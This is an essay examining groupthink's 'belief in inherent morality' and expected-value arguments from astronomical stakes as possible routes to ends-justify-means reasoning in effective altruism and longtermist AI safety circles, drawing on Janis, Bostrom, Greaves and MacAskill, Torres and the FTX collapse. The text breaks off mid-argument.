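# Moral self-image and ends-justify-means reasoning in longtermist AI safety circles

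## What did Janis mean by belief in a group's inherent morality?

Belief in inherent morality, as the American psychologist Irving Janis described it, means that members take their group's goodness for granted and so stop asking whether what it is about to do is right. It is one part of groupthink, a social psychology term for poor group decisions that result from members wanting to agree with one another. Janis named the pattern in *Groupthink*, a 1971 article for *Psychology Today*, after finding it behind several American foreign policy disasters. He developed the idea in a book, *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), and expanded it for a second edition in 1982.

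Critics make a similar complaint about effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and especially about its members who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Many of those members believe that the whole human future may depend on their work. That belief gives them an unusually good reason to think well of themselves and an unusually strong argument for accepting some harm now in return for a vast benefit later. Whether they reason this way is an open question, and Janis's theory only partly helps answer it, because his description of the failing is much better than the evidence for it.

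### The eight symptoms

Janis began with a question President Kennedy asked after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which was how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. The advisers included some of the ablest people in American government, so stupidity did not explain the decision. Janis read hundreds of documents on this and other decisions, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and concluded that the pressures of a close-knit group had caused the failures. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reproduces his 1972 definition of groupthink, which describes people so involved in such a group that their wish for unanimity overrides their wish to weigh the alternatives realistically. The result, Janis wrote, is "a deterioration of mental efficiency, reality testing, and moral judgment".

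He listed eight symptoms:

1. an illusion of invulnerability, which makes members take extraordinary risks
2. shared rationalisations that explain warnings away
3. belief in the inherent morality of the group
4. stereotypes of opponents as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to matter
5. direct pressure on anyone who voices a doubt
6. self-censorship
7. an illusion of unanimity, because members take silence for consent
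8. "mindguards", members who shield the leader and the rest from unwelcome information

### How the belief works

Janis described this belief, his third symptom of groupthink, in two sentences. Members "believe unquestionably in the inherent morality of their in-group", and this belief inclines them to ignore the ethical consequences of their decisions. Earlier in the article, he explained why the belief has this effect, remarking that groups whose members are gentle with one another can be brutal towards outsiders.

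Members see their group as humane and high-minded, which may well be accurate, and they assume that a plan from such a group is probably decent. If one of them has a qualm about the plan, voicing it would imply that the group could do something inhumane. That would slight colleagues the member likes, and it is an unpleasant thing to think about oneself. So the member keeps the qualm back, or never quite lets it form. The others hear no objection and conclude that the plan is morally acceptable.

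Janis thought that people adopt this belief because it relieves the strain of sharing responsibility for a grave decision. They prop up one another's self-esteem, and assuming that the group is good spares them shame and guilt. He also thought that their idea of morality changes. The Yale Alumni Magazine quotes him as saying that members come to "consider loyalty to the group the highest form of morality", a standard by which raising an ethical objection is wrong.

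Janis argued that fear plays little part because members of a close group feel accepted and so have less reason to dread punishment for speaking out. As the group grows closer, members develop a stronger inner reluctance to cause disunity, which they experience as honest agreement. An employee who sees that a plan is wrong but keeps quiet to protect a salary is still at fault, but that silence isn't evidence of what Janis described.

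A group can show this symptom even when its members discuss ethics. In 1966, President Johnson and his closest advisers met for lunch on Tuesdays to choose bombing targets in North Vietnam. They graded each target on four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties. Janis suspected that the grading made them feel justified because they had taken the casualties into account, though he admitted that he had little evidence for this. The passage is still the most useful in the article for studying a movement that prides itself on weighing harms and benefits, because it describes people who include a harm in a calculation without ever asking whether it belongs in one.

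### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 some 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed on the south coast of Cuba to start a revolt against Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Janis took his main illustration of the morality symptom from the meetings that led up to the landing, particularly what happened to two men's objections.

One was the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House. In February he warned in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the world would hold the United States responsible however well it disguised the operation, and that massive protest and sabotage would follow across Latin America and beyond. But he said very little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took him aside at a birthday party and told him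 that the president had made up his mind and that he should push no further. At the most important meeting, the president went round the table for votes but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about.

The other was Senator William Fulbright, an outsider whom Kennedy invited to speak against the plan. According to Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed*, he denounced it out of hand as the wrong thing for the country to get involved in. Janis writes that Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking anyone to respond. Bowles (1961) also objected, telling Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing", but according to Janis, Rusk did not pass this on to the group.

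The story shows that serious objections came up and got no answer, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Schlesinger's opening argument to Kennedy was about the reaction abroad, which is at least as much a matter of prudence as of ethics. When he later reproached himself for keeping silent, he blamed the circumstances of the discussion and did not say he had trusted the group's goodness. The psychologist Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989 and counted the Bay of Pigs as one of two in which members went along in public without agreeing in private. That is self-censorship, the sixth symptom, and it fits poorly with the idea that nobody in the room could imagine the group doing wrong.

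The objections did have some effect. Time reported that Kennedy, in deference to such views, ruled out American air support and limited the exiles' own bombers to two strikes before the landing. He scaled back the operation but did not reopen the question of whether to mount it. Judging by documents and memoirs that came out after Janis wrote, Kennedy seems to have weighed his options mainly by the political damage each would do him, a motive that has little to do with group feeling. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another explanation, that a "runaway norm" carried the group along. Nobody has produced a record of an adviser reasoning that the plan must be all right because the people behind it were good.

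### How well the theory has stood up

Writers on management and politics have invoked groupthink far more often than researchers have tested it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies, roughly one a year since Janis published. Those studies rarely found the full set of effects. Few of the experiments produced the bad decisions the theory is meant to explain, and none confirmed Janis's proposed chain from conditions to symptoms to defective decisions. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the same literature more sympathetically and still thought it too early to judge whether the theory is valid.

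Historical case studies support Janis's theory better than laboratory experiments do. The most careful study that Esser found, by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with profiles of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal vigilant group. The researchers agreed with Janis on all seven cases he had classified, and they also classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink. But close-knit groups were hardly more prone to groupthink than others, although Janis had made closeness the central condition. Laboratory studies also found that closeness mattered little. They more consistently support a different cause, a leader who pushes a favoured solution, and give some support to a lack of orderly procedure.

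Aldag and Fuller point out a problem with the historical method. Most case studies start from a known fiasco and look for symptoms of groupthink, and people who know that a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. Anyone who looks back at a scandal in EA risks making the same mistake.

Later studies have not given the theory much support. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, studied all 24 of its variables together in videotaped discussions among 64 groups of four, and confirmed 2 of Janis's 23 predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, adds that seven of the remaining relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and concludes that the idea survives on faith and hindsight. That is a little harsh as a reading of Park's study, which brought groups together for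 the occasion and had them play roles, conditions very different from those of a president's advisers deciding on an invasion. Still, the fact that nobody can test the theory fairly in a laboratory is not evidence for it. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the 24 variables.

Findings on belief in inherent morality are thin and contradictory. Esser tabulated which symptoms analysts reported in which cases. Janis regarded the Watergate cover-up, in which President Nixon and his aides hid their links to a burglary, as his best example of groupthink, and he found all of the eight symptoms there except belief in the group's morality. Bertram Raven, who studied a wider circle of Nixon's men in 1974, did find it. The disagreement is worse over the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in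 1986, because two analyses drew mainly on the same official report. One team found all eight symptoms, while Esser found five, not including morality. If competent analysts can disagree about the symptom after reading the same report, a verdict on a whole movement deserves some suspicion.

Experiments add little evidence about this symptom. In one, researchers compared groups whose leaders had a strong or weak need for power, measuring moral concern in the discussion along with the number of facts and proposals. Groups whose leaders had a strong need for power mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer proposals, but Esser lists no effect on moral concern. In another, student teams whose leaders promoted a favourite solution were more likely to report a sense of the group's morality. Questionnaires have trouble separating this symptom from the others. Following an earlier review by Park,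 Esser advises asking members about their own beliefs, because outsiders cannot observe most of the symptoms and members cannot know what the others are thinking.

*The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) surveyed 108 employees in 30 company teams about a crisis each team had recently faced. Belief in the group's morality clustered with the illusions of unanimity and invulnerability. Surprisingly, teams that scored higher on this cluster reported better performance (a correlation of 0.47) and fewer defects in their decisions. This may be because believing in one's group raises morale.

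I wouldn't put much weight on that, however, because the cluster was an unreliable measure and employees answered after the event, when a team that had done well could easily remember itself as moral and united. The morality item was also flawed, because members of a team that had examined the ethics carefully would say they had believed their solution was right "in the face of ethical consideration". Performance meant resolving the crisis efficiently, which a team can do while treating outsiders badly.

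A later revision of the theory suits this question better than the original. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues proposed that groupthink is an effort to protect a group's shared good opinion of itself from a threat. They gave some groups a label and a sense of similarity, and told some that trainers would show a video of them to classes if they did badly. Groups that received both treatments made poor decisions, but such groups decided better when the researchers gave them an excuse for failure in advance. The experiment threatened the groups' sense of competence, so it does not show that people protect a *moral* self-image in the same way, but it makes the idea more plausible than the Bay of Pigs does.

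### From a committee to a movement

Janis studied groups small enough to sit around a table. He thought the symptoms might appear in business or any other field, but only where "small, cohesive groups make the decisions", and Aldag emphasizes that Janis had moments of extreme stress in mind. Critics now accuse thousands of people of the same failing, and those people don't form one group.

Effective altruists are the broadest circle. The movement took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and its members try to do as much good as they can through their donations or careers. Many of them care mostly about malaria or factory farming. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and other community programmes for the movement.

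Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The view's best-known defenders are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism (EA). Most people who call themselves longtermists have some tie to EA, though many effective altruists reject longtermism.

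AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. They work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at non-profits, in universities and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Many entered the field through effective altruism (EA). Others have never been involved in EA, and a researcher who expects AI to become dangerous within ten years can be worried without holding any theory about the far future.

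The circles are connected by shared funding and discussion. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it funds global health work as well as AI safety. Much of the debate takes place on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. LessWrong is the home of the "rationalists", who try to reason with less bias and who overlap with both effective altruists and safety researchers.

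The FTX scandal affects all of them. FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges until it collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. A year later, a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, its co-founder and chief executive, of fraud. He had gone into finance to give his earnings away, after MacAskill suggested the idea. FTX money paid for the Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist projects, including work on AI safety.

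The longtermist AI safety movement has no single leader and does not meet or make decisions as a body. Its members also criticise one another at length in public, unlike the committee members Janis described, who kept their doubts to themselves. His account can apply directly to committees within the movement, such as a charity's board, the staff who choose a foundation's grants, or the handful of people who ran FTX. At most, the part that applies to the wider movement is members' good opinion of the group, which they bring to those committees. A few donors supply much of the movement's money, and many members are friends and housemates as well as colleagues, which might strengthen that opinion. McCauley found that isolation from outsiders, similarity of members and a leader with a favoured plan were the best predictors of groupthink in Janis's cases, and one can look for all three in a community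 as well as in a cabinet.

### Four tests

Janis set his own bar high. In a 1989 book that Aldag and Fuller quote, he insisted that a few symptoms are not enough and that an analyst must find practically all of them, along with the conditions that produce them and the defective decisions that follow. Finding one symptom in EA would therefore not show that EA suffers from groupthink. The narrower claim, that this one description fits, needs four things to be true:

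1. Members held the group to be specially moral. Thinking the cause important is not enough: a surgeon can think surgery vital without supposing that surgeons are better people.
2. Ethical objections went unraised, or members dismissed them, for that reason. Fear for a grant, ignorance of the facts and awe of a rich donor all produce silence too.
3. Harm followed, and followed from the decision that members failed to question.
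4. No rival explanation fits better, whether greed, ambition, carelessness or an honest mistake.

The Bay of Pigs easily passes the third test but does not clearly pass the others, so a case in EA that fails one of them may be no weaker an example than the one Janis based the symptom on.

Janis hardly considered the rival explanation that matters most for longtermists, which is that people examine the ethics of a harmful act and conclude that the end justifies it. The advisers he studied never properly examined the ethics of what they were doing. The two can occur together, since a person sure of being good may check an ends-justify-means argument less carefully, but they call for different remedies. More open discussion might help the advisers, though it would not help a group that has already discussed the matter thoroughly and talked itself into a bad conclusion.

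## How can astronomical stakes make a harmful act look right?

Longtermists could come to accept a harmful act by calculating its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone estimates how many people could live in the future, multiplies that number by how much the act would change the chance that they ever exist, and compares the result with the harm the act does now. The claim of astronomical stakes is that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny change in that chance can seem to outweigh almost anything else.

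### How many people might live

The best-known version of this argument comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He got a far larger figure, about 10²⁹ lives a second, by assuming that people could live as computer simulations powered by the stars.

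Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hurry or delay settlement by a few decades at most, so the chance that settlement happens at all matters far more than its timing. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, could therefore replace the rule "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!".

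Bostrom thought that many non-utilitarians should agree, provided they add up welfare across people and don't heavily discount future welfare. The conclusion is weaker for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For that person, the main harm of extinction would be the loss of about 40 years from each living person's life, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty. Bostrom added that extinction would be much worse for that person if some people alive today might otherwise survive to enjoy the settled universe.

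In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, even without space settlement or digital minds. That is the number of lives if a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years and each lives for a century. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this passage at the start of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series arguing that such estimates are inflated.

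Doubting that the future will be large makes little difference to the expected number of future lives. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to it. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the largest future that the person making the estimate is willing to consider.

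### A million deaths for ten million expected lives

With Bostrom's smaller figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million expected lives. An act that achieved this by killing a million people would therefore come out nine million ahead. Harming some people as a means to a greater good is called instrumental harm. This example is invented, but it needs only the premises above and the assumption that only the total matters.

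The calculation changes if the act could backfire. Killing a million people might, for instance, start a war or turn governments against the people trying to prevent extinction. If this possibility adds two in a billion to the chance of extinction, the act loses twenty million expected lives and saves ten million. That is a net loss of ten million, not counting the million people killed.

In general, if there are *N* future lives, the act has a probability *p* of preventing extinction and a probability *q* of causing it, and it kills *H* people now, the total is:

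*N* × (*p* − *q*) − *H*

With the numbers above, the act's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in ten billion. Nobody can measure either probability nearly that precisely. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no similar cases to count, and nobody can run an experiment to estimate them.

A bigger future makes this problem worse. With 10³² future lives, the million deaths hardly affect the total, and the verdict depends on whether *p* is even slightly larger than *q*. Astronomical stakes therefore don't reliably favour harmful acts. Both *p* and *q* are guesses, and larger stakes magnify any mistake in them. A person who already wants to go ahead can usually think of one more way the act might help.

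Greaves and MacAskill discuss a milder form of this worry, about money spent on AI safety. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their view is reasonable for a research grant, which is meant to make AI safer and doesn't hurt anyone. It is much harder to believe for a fraud or a killing, because the outcome includes how the victims and the authorities react.

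They also accept that there is little objective guidance on the key numbers. In reply, they work out how pessimistic someone would have to be for the argument to fail. If there were only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and a billion dollars reduced that chance by only 0.001% in relative terms, then $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on malaria nets. They think these assumptions are unreasonable but admit that this is contentious. Even if they are right that *p* can't be so small, that doesn't show that *p* is larger than *q*, which is what matters for an act that could do great damage.

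Greaves and MacAskill also raise a harder case, in which someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never have thought of science. They answer that people can only decide on the considerations they have, while leaving room in the calculation for possibilities they haven't thought of. That may be a fair defence of expected value as a theory of rational choice, but it offers little protection to the victims, since a medieval crusader could have met the same standard.

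### Double or nothing

Maximizing expected value can lead to strange conclusions even when the probabilities are known. In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham. He also felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring about the expected total and not about how widely the outcomes vary.

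Cowen then asked whether he would play a game of double or nothing, and keep playing it, with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would double the value, since people might have colonised it eventually anyway, and he asked how anyone could know that the offer was genuine. With those caveats, he went along with the hypothetical.

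Cowen asked whether this wouldn't lead to nonexistence through the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin-tossing game that has infinite expected winnings but that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2) and the chance that any remain by 0.51.

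| Rounds | Earths if every round goes well | Chance of having anything | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

After ten rounds, the expected total is about 1.22 times what it was at the start, and there is a 99.88% chance that nothing exists. The expected total is higher only because it includes a tiny chance of 1,024 Earths. A risk-neutral player has no reason to stop, since the next round raises the expected total by another 2%. A player who never stops is practically certain to lose everything, even though every bet looked favourable.

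A player needs very little caution to refuse the opening bet. Someone who valued the second Earth at 5% less than the first would turn it down, because a 51% chance of gaining 0.95 does not quite offset a 49% chance of losing 1. The trouble comes from combining strict risk neutrality with a willingness to stake everything.

A utilitarian who followed Bostrom's rule, "Minimize existential risk!", would refuse the bet in Cowen's game because it carries a 49% chance of destroying the world. But Bostrom derived that rule from the aim of maximizing expected welfare, on the assumption that nothing else people can do now would compare with reducing the risk of extinction. In Cowen's game, doubling the world does compare, so the same aim recommends taking the bet. Someone who reasons this way could therefore stop being cautious about extinction if their estimates of the stakes or the odds changed.

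Cowen then asked whether utilitarianism had any implications that Bankman-Fried could not accept. Bankman-Fried declined to give a limit and instead talked about how confusing the mathematics becomes when infinite happiness is possible. Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) returned to the bet two years later, when the bet looked much worse. Still, an answer to a podcast hypothetical is weak evidence of how a person would treat customers' money.

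Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a large, nearly certain good for a tiny chance of a far larger one. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They regard reliance on such reasoning as one of the most plausible ways the case for strong longtermism might fail.

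They nevertheless lean towards accepting it, because the alternatives have odd results too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but with a much bigger prize. Anyone who accepts the sure thing at the start but refuses the long shot at the end must, if their preferences are consistent, refuse a step somewhere in between. At that step, no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny drop in the odds.

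Greaves and MacAskill add that the chances aren't always so small. They suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, and people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. But a person who gives $10,000 changes the odds by only about one in ten billion, and they concede that no everyday comparison supports acting on a chance that small. An individual tempted to do harm for the sake of the far future will often have a similarly small chance of making a difference.

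### Could the argument excuse atrocity?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thinks astronomical stakes could make a harmful act look right. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will exist in the far future. If the increase is one millionth of one percentage point, the expected number of lives is the same for both buttons, and Torres writes that the two philosophers would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

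Torres also cites a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance of an enormous future population, most of it digital. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ (a hundred billion billion) would then be worth as much as saving 10²⁰ lives. Torres infers that, by this reasoning, it would be right to sacrifice billions of living people for an even smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom has also called the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, "mere ripples" in the long view, though he acknowledged how tragic they were for the people affected. Torres concludes that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and that people who believe the stakes are so high may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way.

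Part of this objection is unfair. Both of Torres's buttons help people, and choosing to save one group is different from killing the other. Bostrom's calculation compares the sizes of two goods and does not recommend killing anyone to get the larger one. But the objection still applies to strict consequentialists. They judge acts by their outcomes, as all consequentialists do, and see no basic moral difference between letting a million people die and killing them. For them, showing that one good is larger already amounts to advice to pursue it, even if that requires killing.

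Torres is no less critical in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), which sums up effective altruists' advice about taking morally dubious jobs in order to donate the pay as "Forget your moral integrity". This is a hostile paraphrase, and nobody in the movement puts it that way in the passage Torres discusses.

Longtermists will find Peter Singer harder to dismiss, because he is a utilitarian whose work on poverty helped inspire effective altruism. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warned that focusing on extinction can make every other problem look trivial while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve humanity's odds of surviving and spreading beyond Earth (quoted from the version republished by Common Dreams). He took the point from Torres, so his warning is not independent support for it.

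Singer compared the danger to that of Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes, and to that of the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich". He did not suggest that any present believer would condone atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had not foreseen what a regime would do in his name.

The comparison shows that a glorious future can serve as an excuse for crimes, but not that the excuse causes them. People have also killed for their religion or their nation without counting future lives. Longtermism differs in that its calculation has no obvious limit on the harm it could justify. A nationalist might think some number of deaths too many to justify victory, whereas 10⁴⁵ possible lives can outweigh any number of deaths on Earth.

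Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now, such as getting them out of poverty and into education. This avoids much of the problem with tiny probabilities, because an act that does good today can be justified without guessing about the far future.

A newer criticism comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. He is describing a possible motive, not a known plan, but the estimates of future lives are compatible with it. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable. If most of the future's value belongs to digital minds, the calculation first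 used to argue for protecting humanity might support replacing it.

These arguments reached a much wider public in September 2026, when the national press discovered effective altruism, as Smith (2026) observed with some amusement in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*.

### Why a priority is not a permission

Longtermists reply that ranking problems by importance does not determine what anyone may do about them. A surgeon who believes that nothing does more good than transplants still has no right to take a healthy passer-by's organs. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls this a "logical gap" between what would be best and what a person ought to do. In *Staking Our Future*, he mentions side constraints, limits on action that hold even when breaking them would bring a better outcome. People may also be free to put their own interests first when doing the most good would require too great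 a sacrifice.

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish what is best from what people ought to do. When they compare benefits to the far future with benefits to people now, they count only far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm". To get from what is best to what people ought to do, they add the premise that people ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious side constraint stands in the way. They think this condition holds for the decisions they have in mind, which are mostly about where to give money and which career to choose, but anyone who used their argument to defend a massacre would have to leave out one of its premises.

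In a footnote, they ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They think not, because a ban on something so serious may be absolute or close to it, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

This answers the charge that their theory calls for atrocity, but a critic may want a firmer answer. A side constraint that is only "close to absolute" might still give way when 10⁴⁵ lives are at stake. The claim that a harmless alternative nearly always exists is a prediction about the world, and a frightened or impatient person may not believe it. Strict consequentialists also can't use this reply, because they reject side constraints.

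Some philosophers deny that many tiny benefits can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person. They would reject the calculation in the worked example, where each future person gets only a minute improvement in the chance of existing and the million victims lose their lives. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of such views. Greaves and MacAskill object that these views rule out too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any particular person, yet may still have had a duty to fight. They admit that, unlike in their own case, the soldier isn't giving up a chance to save many identifiable people.

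Constraints are also harder to state than they look. Ordinary acts, such as driving to the shops, change who meets whom and when, so they have vast and unpredictable effects on later generations, some of them harmful. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show that if the usual constraints against doing harm cover such effects, they imply that people should do as little as possible. A workable constraint has to prohibit acts like fraud and murder while still permitting ordinary ones.

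Lesser wrongs are much easier to justify by appeal to high stakes. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as a fact that minor constraints give way when a huge amount is at stake, and they cite the common objection to Kant's view that one must not lie even to save a friend's life. Most people would agree that lying is acceptable in that case. But someone who believes the whole human future is in danger will think the stakes are always high, and could accept everything Greaves and MacAskill say about the guillotine while concluding that a misleading statistic or a broken promise is justified.

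## What do longtermists say forbids harmful means, and does the prohibition hold?

Longtermists were warning one another against doing harm for the greater good long before FTX collapsed in November 2022. They argued mostly from consequences, saying that people judge badly when they have something to gain and that a scandal would probably hurt the cause more than the misdeed could help it. These arguments rule out most frauds, but they are less secure against someone who thinks humanity's survival may depend on breaking a rule just this once. Firmer prohibitions require giving up the idea that only outcomes matter.

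### The warnings before FTX

The most influential warning, and one of the oldest, is Yudkowsky's (2008) *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which proposed that people adopt rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe", because human brains are too good at finding noble excuses. He developed the idea in a follow-up six days later. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki calls such rules *ethical injunctions*, defines them as "rules not to do something even when it's the right thing to do", and gives the example of robbing a bank for a good cause.

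People kept telling Yudkowsky to lie about the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, to win more support. He thought they had no idea of the risks. A liar has to hide every truth that might expose the lie, and a deception that works several times can then fail badly enough to wipe out everything it gained.

CEA put a commitment to honesty in writing in March 2017. In *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, MacAskill (2017) listed integrity as one of five principles because he considered trust, cooperation and accurate information essential to doing good. Ord, Singer and several EA organisations endorsed the list. MacAskill had first wanted a panel that could make recommendations when someone violated the principles. People worried that it would concentrate influence and cause squabbling, so he left enforcement to community norms.

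Ord also gave a warning in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. He wrote that when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, people come to feel they may do whatever success requires. He told readers never to give in to this feeling, because one person without integrity could stain the whole cause.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, three months before the collapse. He argued that simple calculations that justify doing harm by its good consequences are almost always wrong in practice. He was warning against naive consequentialism, which means choosing each act by directly estimating its outcomes, without allowing for one's own error and bias or for the value of rules and trust. He added that harming people is "plausibly" wrong even when it would produce the best outcome.

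MacAskill also used the slogan "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour" when praising an animal welfare campaigner. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) quotes it while criticising the book's history of abolition, which it says barely explains the Haitian revolution and seems to leave out the American Civil War. This criticism suggests that MacAskill paid too little attention to violent struggle, whereas other critics say his ideas encourage violence.

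The last and frankest warning came from Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which funded CEA. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that he no longer thought EA's core ideas were simply sound. He argued that maximizing one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible plan unless one is very confident that it is the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximize "good", and he thought none of them really knew what that meant.

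Karnofsky asked whether utilitarians should keep promises or tell the truth when a lie would raise more money for the best charities, and found that utilitarians disagreed. He wrote that even if 80% of people in EA concluded in favour of honesty, the other 20% could make the community unusually deceitful, and might also change the calculation for the honest majority. He thought that effective altruists had unusually high integrity, but "more despite utilitarianism than because of it", because most were reasonable people with mixed values who did not live by their most extreme statements. One reader replied that effective altruists are mostly pushed towards moderation anyway, since they want friends, ordinary lives and a good reputation.

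People in the movement did raise the ethical question, whereas Janis found no evidence that most of the presidential advisers he studied had done so. But it is easier to warn against bad behaviour in general than to object to a colleague's specific plan.

### Why a noble reason is weak evidence

Yudkowsky starts from the old observation that power corrupts. Among our ancestors, people who gained power could use it to benefit themselves and their relatives. Anyone who openly planned to do so would have struggled to win support, and the most convincing way to look trustworthy is to believe sincerely in one's own good intentions. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who honestly set out to help the group and then helped themselves. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

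If that is right, the thought "this fraud is justified" will feel the same whether or not it is true. Thinking harder about how justified the fraud seems won't solve the problem, because that judgment comes from the same brain.

The evolutionary part of Yudkowsky's argument is speculative, and early readers of the essay complained that he had told a story without proving it. But the conclusion follows without it, as long as good reasons for breaking a serious moral rule are rare and people sometimes think they have one when they don't.

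Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that breaking a rule is truly for the best in one case out of 1,000, and that a person judges correctly 95% of the time. Both numbers are invented, and 95% is generous. In 100,000 cases, the person's judgements would come out like this:

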